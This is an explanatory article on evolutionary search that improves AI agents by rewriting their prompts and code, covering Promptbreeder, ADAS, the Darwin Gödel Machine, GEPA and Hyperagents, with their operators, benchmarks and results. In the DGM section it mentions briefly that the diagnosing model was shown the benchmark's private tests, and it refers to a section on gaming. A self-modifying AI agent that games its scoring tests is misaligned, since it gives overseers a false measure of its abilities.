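# Evolutionary search over AI agents' prompts and code: Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine

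## What these systems are and where they came from

Evolutionary search over AI agents is a way to improve an agent automatically. A language model alters a copy of the agent's instructions or source code, and a program runs the copy on a fixed set of tasks and uses the score to decide which copies to alter next. Promptbreeder, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, searched over prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives along with a question. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), from the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in 2024, searched over short programs that call a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which a coding agent edits its own source code, followed in 2025 from an overlapping group that included the company Sakana AI.

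### Foundation models, scaffolds and benchmarks

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text and often other data. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. On its own, the model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing between calls. To fix a software bug, it needs other programs to show it the bug report, run the commands it writes, return the results and eventually stop the process. The prompts, tools, workflow and control code that do this make up the scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness". The model and scaffold together are the agent.

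*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, $A = (\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold determines what text the model receives and what happens to its output, so changing $\Sigma$ changes the agent even when $\theta$ stays fixed. For example, the DGM's starting agent had an editing tool that could only show or replace a whole file. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search produced a version of the tool that could show chosen lines and replace a single passage. The same model could then make a small correction without writing out the entire file again.

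Scaffolds made a large difference well before anyone used evolutionary search to improve them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, with the worst human-built scaffold and 28.3% with the best. Changing the scaffold rather than the weights also has practical advantages. Training is expensive, and outsiders can reach many models only through a paid interface that does not expose the weights. Scaffold changes are quicker to make and easier to undo. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for future work because of the computing required.

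*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a coding agent from the ordinary code edits it makes. A repaired program is the product of one task, whereas a change to the agent must remain in the agent and affect how it handles later tasks. The paper therefore excludes AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, because the algorithms improve but the agent that writes them does not. It also requires the retained change to make later work better, which a passing test on the current task cannot establish.

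A benchmark measures an agent's performance on a fixed collection of tasks whose answers are marked automatically. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solves. An evolutionary search uses this score, called the agent's benchmark fitness, to decide which variants will have descendants.

### The loop

In outline, every search of this kind repeats four steps.

1. Choose a parent from the stored versions of the prompt or program.
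2. Have a language model write a changed version of it.
3. Run the new version on benchmark tasks and record its score.
4. Store it with the score, and return to the first step.

This process is evolutionary because it combines copying, variation and selection. Each child starts as a copy of its parent's text, and a change then makes it differ from its parent and siblings. Versions with higher scores are more likely to become parents, so a useful change tends to appear in more and more later versions, where further changes can build on it. Without copying, the search would amount to asking a model for many new designs and keeping the best one. If the search copied and changed versions but didn't select among them, changes would accumulate whether or not they improved the scores.

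Zhang and colleagues explicitly make the comparison with nature, where a mutation arises without any advance check that it will help, and trial then sorts the good from the bad. The comparison is loose in places. The changes in these systems are not blind, because the model that writes them has learned a good deal about programming and, in the DGM, reads logs of the parent's attempts before proposing a change. In ADAS, a new agent may also have no single parent, because the model that designs it sees all the stored agents at once and may draw on several.

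The systems differ most in what passes from parent to child. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as the "program" of a language model and evolves small bundles of text. Each bundle holds two task-prompts, which are instructions for solving problems, and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting them. The order of operations is fixed. The model answers the question under the first task-prompt, then uses that answer and the second task-prompt to produce a final result. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), or ADAS, lets the order of operations evolve too. Its framework of under 100 lines of Python handles basic jobs such as calling a model, and leaves one function, named "forward", to be written by a meta agent (an agent that writes or modifies other agents). The function receives a task and returns an answer. In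 between, it may call the model once or twenty times, use some calls to criticise the output of others, or take a vote. Strictly, ADAS is the name of the whole research area and Meta Agent Search is the algorithm, but most people use ADAS for both. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and passes on a whole code repository, including its tools.

| System | What a variant inherits | What makes the changes | What gives the score | Rounds |
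|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues | Two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt | A language model following the mutation-prompt or another fixed instruction | Accuracy on 100 random questions from the training set | Typically 20–30 generations of 50 bundles |
| ADAS, by Hu and colleagues | One "forward" function | A fixed meta agent running on GPT-4 | Accuracy or a similar measure on validation questions | 25 on ARC grid puzzles, 30 in each of four other domains |
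| DGM, by Zhang and colleagues | The agent's whole code repository | The parent agent itself, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Share of coding tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot | 80, with one new agent in each |

The rounds in the last column are not directly comparable, because the amount of search per round varies between systems. In one Promptbreeder generation, the 50 bundles compete in 25 pairs, and a changed copy of each winner overwrites the loser. Twenty to thirty generations therefore produce roughly 500 to 750 new bundles, compared with 25 or 30 new agents in an ADAS run and 80 in a DGM run. But a Promptbreeder bundle only has to answer short questions, while a DGM agent has to work through software projects.

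All the searches keep some of their machinery fixed. In the DGM, for example, an agent cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive (the stored collection of earlier variants). Hu and colleagues point out that Python can express any computable procedure, so a search over code could in theory arrive at any agent design, but that doesn't mean a 30-round search will find any particular one.

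### The two coding benchmarks

Both coding benchmarks in the DGM experiments give an agent some existing files and an instruction, then run tests on the code it returns, but the tasks are rather different.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must edit the files to resolve the issue. Two groups of tests, which the agent never sees, then check its edits. The first group failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the agent has resolved the issue. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these tests check whether the agent has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

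The original collection contained many tasks that were unfair or close to impossible. In one, the issue was that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored one of its options, but the hidden test checked for a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and removed any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the sample. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. Most are fairly small. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

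Zhang and colleagues chose the Verified set to avoid wasting computation on unsolvable tasks, and they use "SWE-bench" to mean this subset. Its reputation has since declined, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* reference page. OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably already been trained on some of these public projects. Such exposure undermines claims about an agent's absolute ability more than it undermines comparisons between two scaffolds around the same model, which a search relies on.

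The makers of Aider, an open-source coding agent, introduced Polyglot in December 2024 as a more challenging benchmark in several programming languages, with OpenAI's o1 in first place (Aider, 2024). According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it consists of 225 of the hardest problems from Exercism, a site where people practise programming, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. A Polyglot task mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in one file, whereas a SWE-bench repair may span several. Zhang and colleagues added Polyglot partly because it is more obscure than SWE-bench, and so less likely to be in the models' training data. They could also compare the DGM with Aider, which human developers had been tuning against these problems for some time. And since SWE-bench has only Python tasks, they could use Polyglot to test whether the DGM's improvements carry over to other languages.

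On the public leaderboard, a model gets two attempts and receives the test results from the first before making the second. The DGM's agents got one attempt and no test results, so their percentages are not comparable with the leaderboard's. Zhang and colleagues measured Aider again on the same tasks as their own agents.

### Ancestors: bred programs, proofs and stepping stones

The idea of breeding programs is decades older than language models. Genetic programming keeps a population of computer programs, alters them at random, swaps pieces between them and retains those that do best on some test. Its difficulty is that a random edit to a working program usually breaks it. Ren and colleagues describe earlier attempts at self-improvement as searches through vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, and credit foundation models with cutting down the number of changes worth trying.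 Their history begins concrete work on self-improving algorithms with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal, in which a system generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. (Schmidhuber is one of the survey's authors, so a reader may want to allow for some partiality here.)

These systems also resemble EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify and test its own rules of thumb. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and discarded unproductive lines of inquiry by hand. A system that improves itself without such a person needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones.

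Schmidhuber's answer was mathematical proof. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out as a theoretical design, starts with a program in two parts: a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and the quantity it should maximise. That quantity is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime:

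$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ the end of its life. $E_\mu$ denotes the expected value given how the environment may behave. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now yields higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is. The proof must account for the possibility that the search could find a better rewrite later if the code is left alone. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine performs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

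The drawback is that the machine can make only the improvements it can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some truths have no proof in a given formal system, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many proofs that do exist. For agents built on language models, a more practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove whether a change will help. Zhang and colleagues note that even an extra tool for running tests may not help a coding agent, because the effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool designed for one setting can confuse the agent in another.

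The DGM replaces the proof with a test. It makes the change, runs the new agent on a coding benchmark and records how many tasks the agent solves. This justifies the change much less strongly than a proof would. The score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and it measures only the new agent, not the agents that might later be built from it. Zhang and colleagues also openly assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will be better at modifying itself. They argue that editing one's own repository is itself a coding task. That is plausible, but fixing bugs that other people report is not obviously the same skill as deciding how an agent should change.

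A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead tests each new agent and stores any that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. A higher score only raises the agent's chance of being chosen as a parent later.

This tolerance for worse versions comes from research on open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new things without settling on a final answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues, which calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. An open-ended search keeps a variety of versions, including currently inferior ones, because they may lead to better ones. A search that always builds on the current best can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. The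 proof in a Gödel machine was supposed to rule this out, which a benchmark score cannot do.

In the ADAS run on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids, the best agent used an elaborate feedback mechanism to refine its answers. Hu and colleagues traced this mechanism to three ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12: varied feedback, expert judges for particular traits, and simulated human comments. These ideas served as stepping stones, although none had produced a high score when it first appeared.

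## How a language model produces new variants

Genetic programming and the newer searches run much the same loop and differ mainly in how they make changes. A classic mutation operator might replace one variable with another, or a plus sign with a minus, without regard to what the code does. A language model reads the parent's text before writing a variant, so it can change several parts together and keep them compatible. A researcher can also specify in ordinary language the kind of change to make.

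### Random edits compared with a model's edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) proposed using language models as mutation operators for programs, because random edits usually break working code. Many improvements also need several edits that are useless on their own. Suppose that a repair takes five edits, and that a random mutation has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five at once is $(1/20)^5$, or about 1 in 3.2 million. Selection helps little, because a program with four of its five faults repaired may fail its tests just as the original did.

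They compared random mutation with a "diff model" of 300 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A diff records the lines added and removed in one revision of a file. On GitHub, each revision comes with a short commit message that describes its purpose. The diff model had learned to predict the diff from the file and the message, so it could take a new file and message and propose the kind of edit a programmer might have made.

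The test used 4-Parity, a short function that adds up four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the divisor from two to three. A single mutation had to turn the broken function into one that passed its tests, and the diff model's commit message was "Fixed bugs". The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and with all five it had no success in 100,000 trials. The diff model could repair all five. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug, which suggests that the kinds of bug mattered more than the number. A model that has learned how names work in a program can treat four misnamed variables as one mistake. On a second function, a quadratic with up to two of its plus signs changed to minus signs, the second bug again sharply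 reduced random mutation's success rate but did not affect the diff model's.

The comparison favours the model in some respects. The parity function carried a comment explaining what it should return, which only the diff model could use. Parity is also a common programming exercise, so correct versions were probably in the training data. The random operator was simple, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that better ones exist, but they helped it by tuning its mutation rate by hand and restricting it to the type of edit these bugs required. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make several matching changes in one step, but weaker evidence about how much faster a whole search will run.

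Their main experiment was such a search in Sodarace, a simulated world where a Python program specifies a two-dimensional robot made of point masses and springs. The score is how far the robot travels in a fixed time. For each mutation, the search picked at random one of three vague commit messages, which described a change to the function that builds the robot, a change to its parameters, or a small change. None contained information about what would make a robot walk better, so that information could come only from selection. Each run began with one mediocre handwritten program and included 1,024,000 attempted edits. Together the runs produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain that was absent from the model's training data.

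Later systems stopped using the specially trained diff model. Lehman and colleagues had already found that general models from OpenAI, given a suitable prompt or an editing instruction, repaired the parity function more reliably than the diff model did. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) showed that a model given several existing programs in its prompt will continue the pattern with a similar one, without any instruction. This is a form of crossover because the new program mixes several parents.

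### Promptbreeder's operators

Promptbreeder applies the same idea to prompts. Each time it copies a winning bundle over a losing one, it picks one of nine operators uniformly at random to mutate the copy. Some operators produce only a new task-prompt, while others also rewrite the bundle's mutation-prompt, which the next section covers.

The standard operator is first-order prompt generation, which Fernando and colleagues write as

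$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P)$$

Here $P$ is the parent's task-prompt, $M$ is the mutation-prompt, the plus sign means joining two pieces of text, and $P'$ is the text the model writes next. The following example from the Promptbreeder paper is for grade-school maths problems.

1. $M$ begins "Say that instruction again in another way." It goes on to forbid any of the original words and ends, "there's a good chap".
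2. $P$ is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral".
3. The program joins the two, with the label "INSTRUCTION" in front of $P$ and the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT" at the very end.
4. The model continues from the last label, for at most 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), and this continuation becomes $P'$.

A language model continues text, so without the labels it might start solving a made-up maths problem instead of rewriting the instruction.

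The program creates the first generation, which has no parents, with much the same call. It combines a short description of the problem, here the sentence used as $P$ above, with a mutation-prompt from a list of 56 and a "thinking-style" from a list of 39. The thinking-styles are general advice on solving problems, and not all of them suit arithmetic. One is about whether a problem involves "systemic or structural issues", and one of the resulting prompts for the maths problems was an instruction to explain why such issues were not the cause. Other initial prompts were more sensible, such as "Draw a diagram representing the problem". The search needs this variety at the start and relies on scoring to remove the unsuitable prompts.

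Zero-order generation ignores the parent, so it is closer to a fresh start than to a mutation. The model receives the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:", and the program keeps the first hint. Fernando and colleagues included this method so that a population that had drifted away from the problem could return to it.

Three more operators have the model continue a list of prompts. They differ in which prompts the list contains and in what order.

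The simplest version lists the current population of prompts in random order, leaving out any prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of another on the list. (An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.) The list omits the prompts' scores, which might have helped the model identify what the good prompts have in common. When the researchers included scores in preliminary experiments, the model produced copies of prompts already on the list, and they wrote that it "did not understand these fitness values". They note that another group had reported the opposite, and leave open whether other models could use such numbers.

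A second version conveys the scores through the order of the list, which runs from worst to best because the model tends to imitate the last entry. When the heading described this order truthfully, the new prompt came out too similar to that entry. The researchers therefore used a false heading, which says the scores are in descending order. The next line contradicts it by calling the entry still to be written the best. This combination appeared to produce more varied prompts that still resembled the better entries more than the worse ones. The observation comes from preliminary work and probably depends on the model. The operator relies much more on the model's tendency to imitate than on its understanding of the search.

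The lineage operator lists the best prompts from one bundle's history in chronological order, under a heading that describes them as "in ascending order of quality". This may give the model a direction of improvement to extend.

Fernando and colleagues call another Promptbreeder operator Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the naturalist who held that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Here the acquired characteristic is a worked solution that reached the right answer. The model reads one or more such solutions, described as the work of a friend who was given an instruction, and guesses the instruction. Its guess becomes the new task-prompt. This can help when the original problem description is missing or misleading, because the solutions show what the task involves.

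The published example also shows a weakness, which is that a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the working is not. One of the two solutions correctly counts the passwords that contain two letters and three digits. The other is supposed to find the least possible value of $89 - 9a$ for an integer $a$, but no such value exists, since $a$ can be arbitrarily large. Its working consists of two unconnected lines of algebra and a final letter, which evidently matched the answer key. On a question with five options, a guess will be right a fifth of the time. The instruction the model inferred was sound but not very new. It recommends reading carefully, understanding the terms, choosing wisely and double-checking, and all four tips were already in the solutions, which included the earlier prompt.

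After another operator has run, crossover has a 10% chance of replacing the bundle's task-prompt with one from elsewhere in the population. Higher-scoring prompts are more likely to be chosen. Crossover replaces the whole prompt and does not blend the wording of the two.

Fernando and colleagues recorded how often each kind of mutation produced a child that scored higher than its parent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

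| Operator | What the model receives | Children that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The mutation-prompt and the parent, or only the problem description | 12% |
| Population list | Current prompts in random order, without scores | 10.7% |
| Ranked list | Current prompts from worst to best, under a false heading | 12.7% |
| Lineage list | Earlier best prompts from one line of descent | 26% |
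| Lamarckian | Solutions that reached the right answer | 6.3% |

For every kind of change in the table, most attempts failed to improve the prompt. Luck also inflates the success rates, because a prompt's score comes from 100 randomly drawn questions. An exact copy of the parent, scored on a fresh batch, would beat it fairly often. A rate near 12% therefore suggests that a typical rewrite does some harm. The search can still make progress because writing a prompt takes little compute, and one good child in eight is enough for selection to work.

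### ADAS: a proposal, a program and repairs

Unlike a mutated prompt, mutated code can fail to run, and much of ADAS's procedure is meant to prevent this.

Hu and colleagues give the meta agent the whole archive, including each agent's score, and ask for a new agent that is "interestingly new". (Promptbreeder had given up on showing scores to its model, but ADAS came a year later and used GPT-4.) The meta agent then works through these stages:

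1. It describes the idea for the new agent in general terms.
2. It writes the agent's "forward" function.
3. It reviews its own design twice, chiefly to check that the idea is new, and revises it.
4. The program runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code produces an error, the meta agent reviews the design and repairs it, up to five times.
5. The agent enters the archive with its score.

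The model writes the description first so that it decides on a plan before dealing with programming details. The two reviews counter the model's tendency to propose something already in the archive. The repairs address only errors, so an agent that runs without errors but answers badly enters the archive unchanged.

For the ARC puzzles, Hu and colleagues also seeded the archive with five designs by human researchers. The first has the model reason in steps before answering, the second combines several such answers, and the third has the model criticise and correct its own work. The fourth stages a debate between models, and the fifth deliberately gathers different answers before combining them. In round 3, the meta agent made its first important discovery on ARC, an agent that generates several reasoned answers, refines each of them, and combines the best. This arrangement was new to the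 archive, but all of its parts were in the seed designs.

### The DGM: a diagnosis and a feature request

In ADAS, the meta agent receives each earlier agent's score, but a score does not show what went wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead bases each change on a record of a failure.

After choosing a parent, the program takes the log from one task that the parent failed and gives it to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which Zhang and colleagues chose because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. The prompt also includes the parent's source code, the original issue, the parent's attempted fix, the test results and the benchmark's private tests (discussed in the section on gaming). The model must write a summary of what the agent did, a list of possible improvements, a detailed proposal for one of them, a suggestion for implementing it, and a description of the change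 in the form of a GitHub issue. The program passes the implementation suggestion and the issue description to the parent agent, which edits its own repository the same way it would edit any other.

The diagnosis is written as a GitHub issue, so self-modification resembles the benchmark tasks. However, a separate model, o1, reads the evidence and decides what to change, and it stays the same throughout the run, however much the coding agent improves. Zhang and colleagues regard the separate model as a convenience and see no fundamental reason why an agent could not diagnose itself, but their experiments do not test this.

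The prompt instructs o1 to look for improvements that would help with any repository, rather than fixes for the particular issue in the log. It also draws on a fair amount of human experience, warning against loops that could run forever and workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. The version for Polyglot adds detailed warnings about where certain fields must go in a tool's description, which the model relies on to call the tool. A misplaced field could make the tool unusable, and the researchers had presumably seen agents break themselves in this way.

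A diagnosis based on a single failure log may address an unusual problem, and the remedy may be useless or even harmful on other tasks. Its effect on those tasks is unknown until the search scores the child. The search relies on different parents and different logs producing different proposals over 80 rounds.

### GEPA: learning from execution traces

*GEPA* (Agrawal et al., 2025) applies diagnosis to prompts. The method, short for Genetic-Pareto, runs an AI system on a few tasks and records an execution trace of each attempt, consisting of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A language model reads the traces and any evaluation feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites one of the system's prompts. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on more tasks and may build on it later. Promptbreeder's standard operator, by contrast, rewrites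 a prompt without showing the model any answers the prompt produced, so the model has no particular reason to change one part rather than another.

The paper compares GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. In results first published in July 2025, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 10% on average across four tasks, and by as much as 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (complete attempts at a task).

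Agrawal and colleagues' explanation is that a trace contains much more information than a score. If an agent fails because it searched for the wrong name, it gets a low score, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts to discover which action caused the failure. A model that reads the trace may identify the wrong name at once and write a rule about it. This advantage should be largest when rollouts are scarce or expensive. The comparison doesn't establish that prompts can replace training in general, because a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, while reinforcement learning with enough attempts can change the model itself.

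### How many offspring still work

A language model that reads existing code before writing a variant can still produce one that doesn't work. In the Sodarace experiments in *Language Model Crossover*, the largest of three models had 6 billion parameters, and roughly 30% of its offspring were valid robot programs. The proportion was only slightly lower for the smaller models.

Zhang and colleagues report a comparable figure for the DGM, whose offspring are far larger programs. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks that test whether it can still edit a codebase. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents could, and the DGM discarded the rest.

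The share of working agents was lower in both stripped-down versions of the DGM that the researchers ran for comparison. In one, the original agent made all the changes throughout the run, so improvements to the agents never reached the agent that did the editing. In the other, there was no archive, and the search always continued from the latest agent that still worked. In each version, 32.5% of the new agents worked. With 80 new agents in a run, that is 26 working agents, compared with 41 for the full DGM.

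Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that self-improvement makes the agents better at producing further agents. The comparison with the fixed editor supports this, and there is a plausible mechanism: the original agent's editing tool had to rewrite whole files, which gave it more chances to damage something than later agents' tools did. The version without an archive probably does worse for another reason. If a change leaves an agent worse at editing but still able to edit, that agent has to make the next change, and the search can't go back to a better one. The gap of 15 agents is large, but agents in the same run share ancestors. One ancestor's good or bad editing tool can affect dozens of descendants, so 80 agents provide much less evidence than 80 independent trials would.

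The rates from different systems can't be compared directly. A valid Sodarace program only has to describe a legal robot, while a working DGM agent has to operate tools and edit a repository. ADAS also repairs many failures before they are counted. But in all these systems, a large minority, and often a majority, of the model's edits to working code break it.

### The pull towards familiar designs

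Unlike random mutations, which favour no particular design, a language model's edits tend to resemble the kinds of code and advice in its training data. This is why they work as often as they do, and it also affects which designs a search is likely to find.

Lehman and colleagues note that a language model alone has little to offer when the programs are far from anything in its training data, whereas genetic programming can in principle search any space. They saw this problem in their own experiment, where the diff model made more useful changes when a robot was built through an ordinary-looking Python class than when the program listed its parts directly in a data structure. Both forms could describe the same robots, but the class looked more like the code in the model's training data. Further training on successful edits from the first runs then greatly raised the share of edits that produced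 runnable programs. Searches that keep the weights fixed cannot adapt the model in this way.

Hu and colleagues treat the same tendency as an advantage. One reason they search over code, rather than over specially designed graphs or networks, is that models already know a great deal about programming. With only 25 or 30 agents in a run, the search had little room for random exploration. The Sodarace search could try a million edits because simulating a robot takes very little compute. When an agent needs hours to work through a coding benchmark, a search can try only a few dozen edits, so each has to be a reasonable guess.

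The discoveries are mostly what one would expect from such guesses. The DGM's agents gained finer editing tools, made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Human engineers had already used all of these techniques in coding agents. The search was still useful because it showed which techniques helped this particular agent, and in which form, since two implementations of the same feature could score very differently. But it did not invent a new kind of agent. In 80 rounds, the search is very unlikely to find a design that the model would almost never propose.

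The Sodarace results are the best evidence that a search can still go beyond what its model learned in training. No single edit needed knowledge of walking robots. The model proposed ordinary changes to Python code, selection kept those that suited the task, and after many rounds the programs were unlike anything in the training data. But this required a very large number of edits and a score that took little compute and was sensitive to small improvements, and searches over agents usually have neither.

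Their designers therefore use other ways to get variety. Promptbreeder removes near-duplicates from its lists. When writing new prompts, it sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, between 1.0 and 2.0. If a search gets stuck, it can also put a string of random characters in front of the prompt. ADAS asks the model for something new, then checks twice whether the result is new. These methods get a wider range of proposals from the model but don't add to its knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the DGM is limited by its foundation model.

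## When the procedure that makes changes is itself changed

In most of the searches described so far, people wrote the mutation operator in advance, and it stays the same throughout the search. A better operator would make every later round more productive, so some systems let the search improve the operator as well. A search is self-referential when it can change the procedure that makes its changes.

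With a fixed operator, progress should slow once the search has found the easy improvements. If the operator keeps getting better, progress could in principle accelerate, with later rounds bringing larger gains than earlier ones. Steady improvement alone doesn't show acceleration, because a search with a fixed operator also improves for a while.

### Degrees of self-reference

ADAS is not self-referential, because its meta agent's prompts and code never change, although the meta agent sees more examples as the archive grows. Promptbreeder evolves the wording of its mutation-prompts. In the DGM, the agent that solves the benchmark tasks also edits its own repository, so an improved editing tool is available for the next edit. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison published in 2025, works similarly but always builds on its best version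 so far. Zhang and colleagues call it the closest system to the DGM.

In the DGM, a separate model decides what to change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the system modify this step too. They point out that adding another agent to improve the meta agent doesn't help, because that new agent would then be the fixed one. They instead make the meta agent part of the program it edits.

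| System | What can change in the procedure that makes changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Nothing | The meta agent's prompts and code |
| Promptbreeder | The mutation-prompts | The instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts, and the set of operators |
| DGM | The tools and workflow that carry out an edit | The diagnosis by o1, the choice of parents and the rules of the archive |
| Hyperagents | The diagnosis as well as the edit | The choice of parents, except in one side experiment |

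In all four, people also choose the tasks and the scoring, and the weights of the foundation model stay the same.

### Hyper-mutation in Promptbreeder

Fernando and colleagues call a change to a mutation-prompt a hyper-mutation, and write it as

$$M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

Here $M$ is the bundle's mutation-prompt and $H$ is a hyper-mutation-prompt, the fixed sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The model's continuation becomes the new mutation-prompt $M'$. The program then applies $M'$ to the bundle's task-prompt $P$, which gives $P' = \text{LLM}(M' + P)$. The child bundle contains both $M'$ and $P'$.

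A second, zero-order version ignores the old mutation-prompt. The program joins the problem description to a randomly chosen thinking-style, and the model writes a new mutation-prompt from these. Promptbreeder picks at random from nine operators, including both versions, so a run with 500 to 750 new bundles should include roughly 110 to 170 hyper-mutations.

A mutation-prompt has no score of its own during the search. It survives if the task-prompts in its bundle lead to more correct answers than those in the rival bundle. Applying $M'$ right away ties its survival more closely to its quality, because a bad mutation-prompt will often produce a bad task-prompt that makes the bundle lose. But a poor mutation-prompt can still survive for many rounds alongside a good task-prompt that another operator wrote. Crossover makes this worse, because it can bring in a task-prompt from another bundle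 and leave the mutation-prompt where it is.

After a run on the grade-school maths problems, Fernando and colleagues calculated a more direct measure, the share of a mutation-prompt's uses that produced a better task-prompt. The search did not use this measure for selection.

Promptbreeder also tests removing the self-referential parts one at a time, using a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. To remove hyper-mutation, the program made an ordinary change to the task-prompt wherever a hyper-mutation would have occurred. This harmed results on most datasets, but the measure was how often the reduced version scored higher than the full one at the same point in the run, which gives little indication of the size of the difference. On every dataset, the most valuable part was the varied rewriting of the problem description, which produces the first generation before any evolution begins.

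A test on ETHOS, a collection of online comments for detecting hate speech, measured how much each component contributed. The researchers replaced the usual problem description with the uninformative "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%. Without hyper-mutation, varied initial task-prompts or varied initial mutation-prompts, it scored 68.7%. Restoring hyper-mutation raised this to 70.4%, and then restoring the varied mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The remaining 7.9 points came from the varied initial task-prompts. Removing only the Lamarckian operator, which infers an instruction from worked solutions, lowered the full system's score to 64.6%.

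Evolving the mutation-prompts added about 1.7 points in this sequence. It might have added more if the researchers had restored it last, when there was a varied population to work on. Even so, most of Promptbreeder's advantage here came from starting with a varied population and drawing on successful answers.

### The assumption behind the DGM

The DGM also uses an agent's benchmark score as a proxy for its ability to modify agents, on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will make better edits to itself.

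In the Polyglot experiment, benchmark performance is less closely tied to skill at self-modification, because two different models used the same scaffold. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-modifications. A change to the scaffold could therefore be selected because it helped o3-mini with programming exercises, whether or not it helped Claude edit a repository.

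Zhang and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, although they meant it to check whether the improvements carry over to other models. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had done the editing, into the best agent from the Polyglot run and tried it on the full benchmark. It solved 33.3% of the tasks, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent with the same model. So the scaffold that had greatly improved o3-mini's score hardly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

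The main evidence for the assumption is how far the search got when the starting agent made every modification.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent, fixed modifier | Best agent, full DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50-task subset | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

The full system did better on both benchmarks, but the version with a fixed modifier achieved about 60% of the full gain (19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot). Most of the improvement therefore did not need self-reference. The fixed-modifier version improved early and then slowed down, as one would expect of a search that cannot improve its own modifier.

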